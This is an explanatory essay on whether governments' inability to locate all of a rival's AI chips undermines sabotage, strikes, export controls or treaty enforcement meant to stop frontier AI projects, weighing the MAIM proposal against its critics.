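# Whether incomplete detection of AI training compute undermines preventive action against it

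## What preventive action against AI compute means and why detection matters

In AI, compute means the chips that train and run AI systems and the processing they deliver. A government that feared a rival's AI project could try to stop it by destroying, disabling or cutting off its chips. Strategists have debated since 2025 whether this would work. One difficulty is that the government may not know where all the chips are. Some writers conclude that missing a few sites would defeat the effort. Others think finding most of the hardware is enough, and still others think rivals should agree on limits and inspections before anyone considers force.

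### Why hardware is a possible target

Training is the stage at which a developer builds a model's abilities. The developer feeds data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this a vast number of times. Nearly all of this work is multiplication of large tables of numbers, which specialised chips do in parallel, far faster than ordinary processors. Training a frontier model (one at the current limit of capability) is too much work for a single chip, so developers link many thousands. Because the chips must keep exchanging results, developers have usually put them close together with very fast connections. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in its brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, reports that the computing resources required for frontier training have doubled roughly every six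 months for a decade, which is about a million-fold increase.

Analysts compare different AI chips by expressing their capacity in H100-equivalents, named after the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw roughly 10 megawatts, so a cluster of 100,000 needs about 100 megawatts. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the operator needs industrial cooling equipment to remove it.

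Compute is much easier to control than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) lists four features that set compute apart from these other inputs to AI. It is detectable, because large clusters take up space and power. It is excludable, because a chip held by one owner cannot also be held by another. It is quantifiable in fairly objective terms, such as operations per second. Its supply chain also runs through a few bottlenecks, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that TSMC alone makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium. They were writing about governance rather than attack, but the features that let a regulator count and withhold chips would also let an adversary single them out.

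Detection works mainly on large clusters, though, and developers may not always need those. Distributed training means training one model across several separate sites connected by a network. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), progress in distributed training, along with better algorithms and accumulating hardware, will at some point let developers push past the current frontier without big data centres. If so, the case for targeting hardware will eventually stop holding, though nobody knows exactly when.

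### Prevention, preemption and the MAIM proposal

The Royal Australian Air Force distinguishes a preventive strike, which aims to keep an adversary from acquiring the capability to attack, from a pre-emptive strike, which responds to an obvious threat. In the AI debate, preventive action includes any attack, act of sabotage or sanction intended to stop a rival's AI project before it becomes a danger, while preemption responds to an attack thought to be imminent.

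A government weighing preemption can look for troops massing or missiles being fuelled, but one weighing prevention has to judge what a data centre will produce in a year or two, and it may get no clear signal. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, raises the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across a wide range of tasks) will emerge in a way that is "neither discrete nor observable".

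The present debate began in March 2025 with *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They proposed that rival states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, and named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They reason that a state that expects a rival to build superintelligence, a system better than people in every strategically important domain, will fear for its survival and act to stop the project, and that a rival that foresees this will hold back. The threatened actions escalate from covert sabotage to overt sabotage to large-scale attacks on many data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to build data centres in remote places and to let each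 other observe them, much as the Open Skies Treaty allowed unarmed overflights. MAIM's defenders believe it does not depend on an attacker finding every chip.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as partly a forecast that great powers will stop each other by force, whether or not anyone recommends it. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, however, judges preventive war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr examined the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a 2025 report for RAND, the American research institute. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* credits MAIM with opening "a necessary debate" but would replace its threats with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

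### Four instruments

A state that wants to stop a rival's project can attack it physically, sabotage it through computer networks, cut off its supply of chips, or enforce an agreement that the rival has signed. These methods require quite different knowledge of where the hardware is.

Physical attack means destroying data centres, or their power supply, with missiles, bombs or drones. The attacker needs coordinates. Such an attack has now happened, though not as a preventive measure. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute, a data-centre body, regards this as the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.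 AWS groups its data centres into separate zones so that if one fails, the others can keep running, but the drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. Amazon told customers to move their work to other parts of the world. Days later, AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption as localised and limited.

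In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the Amazon sites in both countries were still offline. Iran was fighting a war, not trying to stop an AI project, so the episode is weak evidence about whether prevention works. It does suggest that relatively modest weapons can put a data centre out of use for more than six months once the attacker knows where it is, and that customers can move their work to sites the attacker has not hit.

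Cyber sabotage means interfering with a project's software, data or supporting equipment, either over a network or through an insider. It depends more on access than on knowing where the project is. An attacker may corrupt a project without ever locating its buildings, or may know a site's exact location but have no way in. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, treats infiltration and cyberattack as less dangerous options than bombing. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his suggestion that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The headline makes Stokes sound keener on bombing than his recommendations do. He asks Washington to hold a planning exercise in which officials would work through when and how the United States might act against a Chinese AGI project.

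Cyberattack and other sabotage are quieter than missile strikes, but if developers made their projects very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would rest on missiles alone. *Against racing to AGI* describes that situation as dangerously unstable, with a risk of nuclear escalation.

Export controls and sanctions act earlier, by keeping chips, or the machines and parts needed to make them, from a rival. A state can refuse to sell without knowing where the buyer would have installed the goods, so of all the instruments, these depend least on finding sites. But they don't directly affect chips already running. Smugglers can get round them, and so can developers who rent data-centre capacity abroad. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that renting abroad can also get round verification schemes that rely on tracing shipments.

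Enforcement under an agreement differs from the other three instruments because the rival has accepted the rules beforehand and helped to show where its compute is. The parties might set a compute threshold, an amount of computation or hardware above which the agreement restricts or monitors AI work. Each side could then check the other by national technical means, which are satellites, signals interception and other monitoring that a state can conduct without the other side's consent. It could also request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version in which developers give notice before training a highly capable model and compute providers check that notice before granting access, at first only for large training runs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes further and describes countries dismantling data centres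 and chip plants, as the naval powers broke up ships under the Washington treaty of 1922. A party caught cheating might face sanctions or even force, so enforcement can end in the use of the other instruments.

### The objection, premise by premise

Hidden compute is AI hardware whose location or ownership the state considering action does not know. Nobody need have concealed it. Amazon, as AP notes, does not usually disclose how many data centres it operates, and a foreign intelligence service may fail to learn who is renting a given rack of chips even when it knows the building well. The objection to preventive action starts from this hardware:

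1. Preventive action works only if it removes the rival's ability to continue the project.
2. Removing that ability requires reaching all the compute the project could use.
3. Some of that compute will not be found.
4. Therefore preventive action fails.

The objection that incomplete detection undermines preventive action holds only if an attacker cannot reach sites it has not found. This is almost certainly true for missiles but less certain for cyber sabotage, and an export ban can deny replacement chips to a site nobody has located. The objection is therefore strongest against physical attack, and extending it to sanctions requires a separate argument.

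Those who think missed sites defeat preventive action accept all three premises. They can also hold a more cautious version of the third, that even an attacker that had found every site could not be sure of it and would have to plan as though some remained. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the stability of mutual sabotage threats depends on each side having "sufficient visibility" of the other and the capability to act. That wording does not specify how much visibility is sufficient, which is most of the disagreement.

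Those who think finding most of the compute is enough reject premise 2. They reason that a large project needs a lot of hardware, and that scattered remnants may not be enough. Many would also weaken premise 1, since only delaying a rival may achieve what the attacker wanted. The CNAS report gives some indirect support for this. Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. If he is right, a rival that resumes work after a long delay has not necessarily won. But if the first project to succeed gains a decisive lead at once, a delay is worth less, unless the attacker uses the time.

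Advocates of agreement first dispute an assumption behind premise 3, that a state searches alone against a rival that does not cooperate. Some compute will escape such a search, but declarations and inspections change who is searching and what they can see. On this view, the objection may well be sound against unilateral force, and the remedy is to change the conditions of the search.

### Three ways of failing

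Discussions of "detection" tend to conflate three problems. The attacker may not know that a site exists, may know that it exists but misjudge what it is used for, or may know both but be unable to reach it.

Misjudgement is a particular danger with dual-use installations, which serve ordinary commercial or scientific users but could also train a dangerous model. Satellite pictures of the roof will not show how a facility is being used. After the strikes of March 2026, for example, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain facility because it hosted American military work. According to Tom's Hardware, an American Air Force contractor said that classified government workloads stay in facilities inside the United States, but that some contractor data might have been affected. The strikes did affect banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing service across the Gulf. An attacker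 can also leave a training site off its target list because the site looks like any other cloud facility.

A known site may be out of reach because it lies underground or behind air defences. Most data centres today have neither protection. Amazon's have fences, guards and cameras, which are meant to stop intruders rather than missiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider hardening massive data centres prohibitively expensive. The obstacle may instead be political, because a site that is easy to hit can still be too dangerous to attack if it is in a neutral country or on the territory of a nuclear power that has promised to retaliate.

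Suppose a rival has ten sites of equal size and the attacker knows of eight. Analysts have misclassified one of the eight as an ordinary commercial facility, and another is under a mountain, so the attack destroys only six. The residual compute, meaning all the hardware, detected or not, that the rival can still use afterwards, is four sites out of ten, twice what the 80 per cent detection rate implied. Better satellites might have found the two unknown sites, but they would not have made the site under the mountain easier to destroy. If the four remaining sites can work together without loss, a training run that needed three months on all ten now needs seven and a half.

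## The view that missing some sites defeats the action

The attack in the ten-site example delayed the rival by four and a half months. People who think missed sites defeat preventive action would call that a failure, because the rival still finishes its training run and now knows that its enemies are willing to bomb it.

Four replies to *Superintelligence Strategy* make the case most fully. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, is about how little the United States and China can learn about each other's projects. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by the AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney, compares sabotage with nuclear deterrence point by point. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, applies a checklist from deterrence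 theory. The fourth reply is the RAND commentary by Rehman and colleagues. These critics also raise other objections, such as the risk of war.

### Why counting hardware can mislead

A state that watches a rival's data centres learns roughly how much computing the rival can do, but much less about how close it is to superintelligence. In one of AI Frontiers' examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is surging ahead and set sabotage plans in motion, but China is only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Analysts could also underestimate a rival by missing a powerful new model design that didn't add to its number of chips or buildings.

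AI Frontiers therefore recommends that intelligence services track algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning from less data as closely as they track compute. Satellites cannot photograph any of these. The commentary's main evidence is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than American developers were using for frontier models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

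R1 is good evidence that hardware counts can mislead a government about what a rival can build, but weaker evidence that hardware is the wrong target. DeepSeek needed fewer chips than its American competitors, but it still needed them, and destroying them would have interrupted the work. The argument is mainly about when to attack. It bears indirectly on missed sites, because better algorithms can allow a project to continue at a site that was once too small to matter.

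Rapid AI progress adds to the problem. AI Frontiers cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days. A government that feared this could wait for better intelligence and risk being too late, or attack on poor intelligence. Its rival would know about this choice and might strike first.

Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, expects almost the reverse. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* he predicts many small steps, arriving unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would justify an attack. His prediction conflicts with AI Frontiers' on pace, but either pace would cause problems for a state waiting for a clear signal. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months or years is more likely than a sudden jump, and that China would probably notice it in time.

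### Dispersal and hardening

A government that expects an attack can make its compute harder to find and destroy. Wildeford and Delaney point to underground data centres, distributed training, and military projects in hardened facilities. A developer that loses a building can also rebuild it or move the training run elsewhere. AI Frontiers adds that at least a dozen American laboratories are working on frontier models, some at several sites, and that foreign agents would find Chinese laboratories harder to infiltrate than American ones. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted verification to help once development needs less centralised hardware. AI Frontiers objects that these tools don't yet exist and may arrive too late.

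A state can disperse its AI infrastructure before any attack. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its own so that nobody can disable it in a first strike. His former co-author Karl Mueller, writing with David Frelinger in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), similarly recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict. Two of the three RAND critics have thus gone from doubting that an attack would work to proposing measures that would make success less likely.

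However, Delaney describes compute as still very centralised and fairly easy to destroy, and he thinks protecting it would take so much time and money that a rival might catch up in the meantime. If a threat leads a developer to work in a slower and more expensive way, it has had some effect even if nobody carries it out.

RAND's objection about targets goes beyond detection. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This would be true even if the attacker knew where every site was. Nuclear weapons might reach sites the attacker had never found. Delaney notes that a few detonations high in the atmosphere could wreck electrical grids and electronics across the United States and set AI development back by years. But using nuclear weapons this way would risk nuclear war and harm a great many people with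 no connection to AI.

### The odds of finding every site

Suppose a rival has 20 sites and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all of them is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36 per cent, so even an attacker with excellent intelligence would probably miss at least one. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding all 20, it would need a 99.7 per cent chance of finding each. With 200 sites, even a 99 per cent chance of finding each would give it only a 13 per cent chance of finding them all.

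The attacker also has no complete list of sites to check its findings against, so after finding 19, it can't tell whether it has missed any.

This is the best short argument for the view, but it treats any miss as a total failure. On the same assumptions, the attacker misses one site on average and has a 92 per cent chance of missing no more than two. If the 20 sites are equal and the rival needs half its hardware to carry on, missing one or two sites hardly matters.

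Real sites also differ greatly in size. If one campus holds half the rival's compute and 19 smaller sites share the rest equally, overlooking one of the small ones leaves the rival less than 3 per cent of its compute. Big campuses are also generally easier to find. But the rival may put its most dangerous project in a modest, carefully hidden facility, so a list that covers 97 per cent of the compute could still omit the site that prompted the attack.

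The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Suppose the attacker is certain to find 18 ordinary sites but has only a 50 per cent chance of finding each of two secret ones. The average chance per site is still 95 per cent. If finding one secret site does not affect the chance of finding the other, the attacker finds all 20 a quarter of the time. If a single informant would expose both, it finds all 20 half the time. The figure of 36 per cent can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how the rival hides its sites and how the attacker looks for them. When one method of concealment protects several sites, the attacker is also more likely to miss all of them, which the average detection rate does not show.

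### What a strike leaves intact

Training an AI model produces its weights, the final values of its parameters, which the developer stores as computer files. Wildeford and Delaney discuss these files because a spy might steal them, and they think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. Because the files are easy to copy, a developer can also keep a copy in another building, and then losing a data centre doesn't mean losing the model.

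Training runs are recoverable for a similar reason. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last good version they saved. An attacker that corrupts the run may therefore destroy only the work since that save. Destroying hardware would also leave researchers' knowledge intact. Delaney includes frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers among the measures China might take.

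But weights can't be used without chips to run them. A surviving copy of the weights lets the rival keep the model it already had, but it still needs a lot of hardware to train a better one or to run thousands of copies at once. So the argument from weights is much stronger against an attack made after the rival has built the dangerous model than against an earlier one.

An attacker could also make the surviving copy less useful. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be unable to trust its own models with military work. A false claim could work without any access to the project if it were credible enough to worry the owner.

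The rival's leaders may not give up, either. MIRI argues that a government that sees superintelligence as a choice between dominance and subjugation will be extremely motivated to continue, and that a delay may not dissuade it. AI Frontiers expects such a government to tighten secrecy, strengthen its counterespionage and put out false information that understates its progress. A second attack would then have to rely on worse intelligence than the first. MIRI's author reports that American and Chinese players in tabletop exercises commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed development but never stopped it. The author admits that the sample is limited. The players may also have been acting on their prior beliefs, and what governments did after real attacks is better evidence.

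### MIRI's conditions for deterrence

Deterrence means discouraging an action by threatening a response that the other side believes will come and wants to avoid. The deterring state sets a red line, a point beyond which it will respond. MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence to succeed. The right-hand column below, which is not part of MIRI's list, shows what each condition would require a state to observe in the case of AI.

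| MIRI's condition | What the deterring state must observe |
|---|---|
| 1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Nothing directly, but the choice of line decides how hard monitoring will be |
| 2. The state can monitor the red line | The rival's progress or hardware, depending on the line |
| 3. The state can communicate the red line clearly | Nothing |
| 4. The state's capability is credible | The location of enough of the rival's compute, if it threatens to stop the project |
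| 5. The state's will is credible | Enough to persuade its own leaders to accept the risk of war |
| 6. The threatened cost exceeds the rival's potential net gains | The location of enough compute, unless the threat is against something else |
| 7. The rival responds to costs and benefits | Nothing about hardware |

The second and fourth conditions both depend on observation, but one requires knowing how close a rival is to superintelligence and the other requires knowing where its chips are. A state could have either kind of information without the other. For example, it could follow a rival's progress through a well-placed spy and still not know where half the chips were.

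MIRI thinks the main flaw in MAIM is that it lacks clear red lines a state can monitor. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which he thinks would take months to produce superintelligence and would be visible during that time. MIRI replies that this leaves almost no margin for error. Developers can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and they often improve a model considerably after its main training. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance, and no single advance by its rival is big enough to justify an attack.

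The proposal is also circular. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line it can't monitor, and it may need those inspections to monitor the line. MIRI suggests that states might avoid this problem by threatening assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, though it expects states to resist what would amount to blackmail.

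MIRI proposes drawing the red line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the gathering of compute in data centres. This is compatible with AI Frontiers' warning that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a state enforcing a limit on large data centres would not have to estimate how close each one was to superintelligence. It would still have to find them, and everyone would have to give up or postpone some benefits of advanced AI. MIRI does not rule out force either. Its essay begins with a 2023 article by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called for an international moratorium on frontier AI and for participating countries to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

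### A failed attack and a failed threat

The critics often move between claiming that an attack would fail to stop the project and claiming that the threat of attack would fail to deter it. Wildeford and Delaney connect these claims by arguing that a state unsure of success can't make a credible threat. Their argument holds best for deterrence by denial, in which the state threatens to make the project itself fail. MIRI doubts that an attacker could reach enough hardware to do this. It notes that even Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to destroy machinery, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have.

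In deterrence by punishment, by contrast, the state threatens to make the rival worse off even if the project succeeds, and it can do so by attacking targets in well-known locations. Hidden compute does little to weaken this threat. MIRI objects that deterrence by punishment carries much higher risks of uncontrolled escalation.

A threat of denial may also deter a government when the attack would fail. A government with three secret sites does not know whether foreign intelligence has found them. MIRI accepts that cautious leaders might hold back if they thought sabotage was likely enough to succeed. Delaney compares this to Russian flights near NATO territory. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but he thinks the uncertainty restrains Russia.

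A state may also know where every site is and still not dare to attack. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. In that case the threat would fail, and better intelligence would not help.

RAND's warning about instability is a separate concern from whether attacks would work. Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia and may misread what it sees. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend threats of attack as self-defence against a bid for total power. The danger RAND describes could be greater if attacks worked well, since each side would then have more to lose by waiting.

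Delaney's later estimates help show how much of the doubt comes from missed sites. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would attack in ways that delayed American development by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent, though the figures are one researcher's judgement. Hidden compute affects the second estimate, because missed sites shorten the delay, and the third, because a country that can carry on in hardened or scattered sites has less reason to concede. It has little effect on the first. Even if China could find every American data centre, his first estimate would leave a 30 per cent chance that it saw no need to attack them.

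## The view that finding most of the compute is enough

Defenders of MAIM set a lower standard for success than their critics do. In their September 2025 reply in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja say they hope to hold off superintelligence "for some years", until states can move to a more verifiable form of deterrence. An attacker with that aim can miss some hardware and still succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja don't say how much, but several of their arguments don't depend on finding hardware.

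### The biggest sites

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, his post announcing *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks calls the data centres of a hypothetical American crash programme "easy to detect and target". According to *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, which models attacks on AI hardware, a few dozen sites may hold most of a country's compute if developers go on building huge clusters. An attacker who knew only those sites would have found most of the compute despite missing many buildings.

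Hendrycks also made this argument in Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a podcast interview for the legal publication Lawfare. He said satellites would detect any trillion-dollar data centre built in the desert. Frazier, the host, asked half-jokingly about hollowing out a mountain, and Hendrycks didn't really answer. A reader of Hendrycks's post raised the same possibility more seriously, writing that it would be hard to tell from outside a bunker whether the cluster was still being used to catch up with ChatGPT or was already doing AI research beyond human ability.

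Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They are referring to AI's effect on the balance of power, which rivals may judge very differently. Big data centres are easy enough to count, so the argument from size suggests that an attacker could destroy most of a rival's compute, but it doesn't show that the attacker would destroy the part it needed to destroy.

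### How long a delay has to last

Rehman and colleagues object that a rival loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that races at all costs. Such a rival has to spend money on protection instead of research. If other states tie their threats to fully automated AI research, the rival may also choose a less risky method.

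Whether a delay is long enough depends on what the attacker wants it for. Wildeford and Delaney believe the United States and China are only months apart. If so, a delay of six months, the minimum in Delaney's estimates, could wipe out the leader's advantage. But Hendrycks and Khoja want time to negotiate an inspection system and get it working, and six months would probably be too short for that.

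The share of compute that an attacker must destroy rises with the delay it needs. Suppose a training run would take three months on all of a rival's hardware, and that any surviving hardware can work together without loss of efficiency. The attacker must destroy at least two thirds of the compute to delay the run by six months, four fifths to delay it by a year, and eight ninths to delay it by two years. Any of these shares could be called "most of the compute." A real attacker would have to destroy more, because the rival would replace chips and improve its algorithms in the meantime.

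*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* puts the likely delay from physical attacks on compute at roughly one to five years. This is compatible with "some years", but it is strong evidence against the hope that bombing could keep up the stalemate for decades. The author also thinks that delay gained by missile strikes would be less useful, both for avoiding domination by a rival and for research on making AI safe.

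A delay improves safety more if both sides slow down. *Against racing to AGI* treats this as an advantage of deterrence over racing, since each side's threats hold back the other. But Delaney expects the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing with its own. He thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own work in return for an American slowdown.

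### Watching people instead of buildings

Spies might learn of a project even if satellites haven't found its buildings. In the interview with Frazier, Hendrycks said people would notice if several hundred top researchers suddenly went missing. He thinks foreign governments could read American AI companies' internal messages, hack the phones of a few decision-makers, or pressure employees who have family abroad. He doesn't ask the companies to close all these gaps, because he argues that security good enough to keep out a superpower would take many years and make them lose much of their workforce.

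Sources like these can show who is using a data centre and for what purpose, which overhead images don't show. But they may not reveal where it is. An engineer who describes a training run in detail may not know which rented building it is in.

Nearly all of Hendrycks's examples are of China spying on American companies. He says the United States should get better at spying on foreign programmes, but according to the commentary on observability in AI Frontiers, Chinese laboratories will probably be harder to infiltrate than American ones. American companies may also become harder to spy on. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* says that after a few serious incidents, the big cloud companies might disconnect their most sensitive clusters from outside networks, separate their research teams and screen staff properly.

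Hendrycks wants spies to look for missing researchers, but this sign may also become less reliable as AI does more of the research. He describes a company going from about 200 researchers to 100,000 AI copies working around the clock. A government that could do that would need far fewer people for a secret project, so fewer would go missing.

### The escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, from spying to open hostilities, so that a rival can recognise a limited attack as limited. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't systematically set out what an attacker would have to know at each step, but this can be inferred fairly directly from the methods.

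| Step | What the attacker would have to know |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Who is working on the project, and how to reach them or their communications |
| Covert sabotage of training or equipment | A way into the project's software, supplies or staff, though not necessarily its address |
| Open cyberattack on a data centre or its power supply | Which facility or power plant serves the project, and a way into its systems |
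| Physical attack on data centres | The location and purpose of enough sites to cause a useful delay |
| Wider hostilities, or threats to assets unrelated to AI | That the project exists, and what the rival's leaders could not bear to lose |

Only the fourth step needs something close to a list of sites, and Hendrycks hopes that states won't reach it. He told Frazier that physical strikes would be "pretty needless", because an attacker could disable the power plant beside the data centre instead. This is one reason he wants data centres away from cities, where a power cut would affect many more people.

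A commenter on Hendrycks's post doubts that the milder steps would achieve much, arguing that cyberattacks can't reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks and that the United States has dozens of major data-centre campuses belonging to several companies. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* adds that cyberattacks on critical infrastructure tend to work only once, since each reveals a flaw that the victim can then repair. The commenter gives no evidence, and sabotage that quietly spoils a long training run could set the developer back more than an outage would. But if these claims are broadly right, the steps that require the least knowledge of where hardware is also do the least lasting damage, and an attacker who needs a delay of a year would still have to locate the hardware.

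Hendrycks and Khoja say that escalating attacks would also show a rival how worried other states were and how far they might go. If the rival hardened its project, refused to negotiate and carried on, those states would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. Delaney says that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate.

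Covert sabotage is a poor way to communicate because the victim may take it for an accident. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attributing attacks, since the risk of sabotage can deter a state regardless of who is behind it. That is reasonable if the aim is to remove the benefit of racing, but it doesn't explain how a rival would learn whose limits it had crossed. Hardening is ambiguous too. Mazarr recommends it for the United States to prevent a disabling first strike, so a state that moved its chips underground might be preparing a bid for domination or might be afraid of being bombed.

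### Threats that might fail

Hendrycks and Khoja think a state can deter a rival without a precise red line, since the United States has never specified exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. They compare such threats to laws that require people to act "reasonably", which influence behaviour without defining the word.

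An uncertain threat of attack should deter a rival when the rival's expected loss from going ahead exceeds its expected gain. Suppose that, compared with holding back, the rival gains *G* if its project succeeds and loses *L* if an attack stops it. Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the chance that an attack would succeed. The rival does better to hold back when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss equals the gain, any chance above 50 per cent deters. The threshold falls to 25 per cent if the loss is three times the gain, and rises to 80 per cent if the loss is a quarter of the gain.

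The objection from Rehman and colleagues amounts to setting *L* at zero, because the rival would also lose its programme by holding back. The rival would then be deterred only if an attack were certain to succeed. The ladder partly answers this objection, because the cost of hardening and the prospect of wider hostilities both raise *L*. If the rival had enough at stake beyond the project itself, an attacker that had found only half the hardware might still deter it.

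Deterrence depends on the rival's own estimate of an attack's chance of success. A government that trusts its concealment might put that chance at 10 per cent when foreign spies have already found the site and the true figure is 90. The other side could correct this by revealing what it knew, but then the rival could move the hardware and look for the informant. Hendrycks and Khoja don't discuss this case. They recommend continual dialogue, and early escalation where dialogue fails, but a limited attack on a well-known data centre wouldn't show the rival that anyone had found the secret one. Uncertain threats also work best on cautious leaders, which a government confident enough to build a secret site may not have.

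Hendrycks and Khoja also reject comparisons with nuclear deterrence, such as Wildeford and Delaney's. They say these comparisons treat MAIM as a form of retaliation, when its purpose is to disrupt the project itself. This deals with some of the criticism, but it makes MAIM a threat of denial, and missing some sites weakens that kind of threat far more than it weakens a threat of punishment.

A state could avoid this problem by threatening assets other than compute, as the last step of the ladder allows, but it would have to persuade the rival that it would carry out the threat. Hendrycks told Frazier that China could take down an American power grid without much difficulty but doesn't, because the United States would probably do the same in return. By the same reasoning, American leaders might not believe a threat to their grid over an AI project. Delaney mentions sanctions and proxy wars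 as other kinds of pressure. Sanctions would hurt the state imposing them less, so the threat is easier to believe, but a government that thought superintelligence would decide its survival might well put up with them. Delaney also notes that China took little action after many of its past "final warnings", so Washington could mistake a serious one for a bluff.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the danger, and remark that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but until attitudes change, a threat of wider war over a data centre will be hard to believe.

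### Cutting off new chips

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, advanced AI chips depend on suppliers that are easy to disrupt, and a powerful state could cut off the flow "for months or years". This may be the best answer to the problem of hidden compute, because a secret site needs new chips to grow and to replace those that wear out.

The effect could be large because AI hardware is accumulating fast. Suppose a rival's compute doubles every year and it has hidden a tenth of what it owns today. At that rate, it would have eight times its present total in three years. If it gets no more chips, the hidden tenth would be little more than 1 per cent of that, even if the attacker never finds or damages the secret site.

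*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* supports this argument, but mainly for early action. In its model, destroying chip factories early delays a rival far longer than destroying even 90 per cent of its existing compute. That advantage fades around the time powerful models appear, because the rival has by then installed most of the chips it needs. This conflicts with the escalation ladder, which reserves severe measures until late, when the danger is plain. A government would have to cut off supplies before it had the evidence to justify it.

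China and the United States also differ in how easily they can cut off each other's compute. TSMC's factories mainly supply American companies, so China could do great damage by attacking the factories or blockading Taiwan. But China also depends on imported and smuggled Nvidia chips, so it would be cutting off part of its own supply. An attack might also frighten the US government into giving most of the country's remaining compute to the leading American laboratory, which could then have more than before. The United States has the easier option of refusing to sell chips to China. The record of its export controls will show how well that works against smuggling and the rental of chips abroad.

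Hendrycks and his co-authors haven't developed the supply argument very far. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks says that their proposals for tracking chips focus on rogue states and terrorists, and he describes denying compute to powerful states only as "worth considering". He and his co-authors also want states to make high-end chips at home so that a crisis over Taiwan can't interrupt supplies. A country that followed this advice would be much harder to cut off, and its hidden sites could keep growing.

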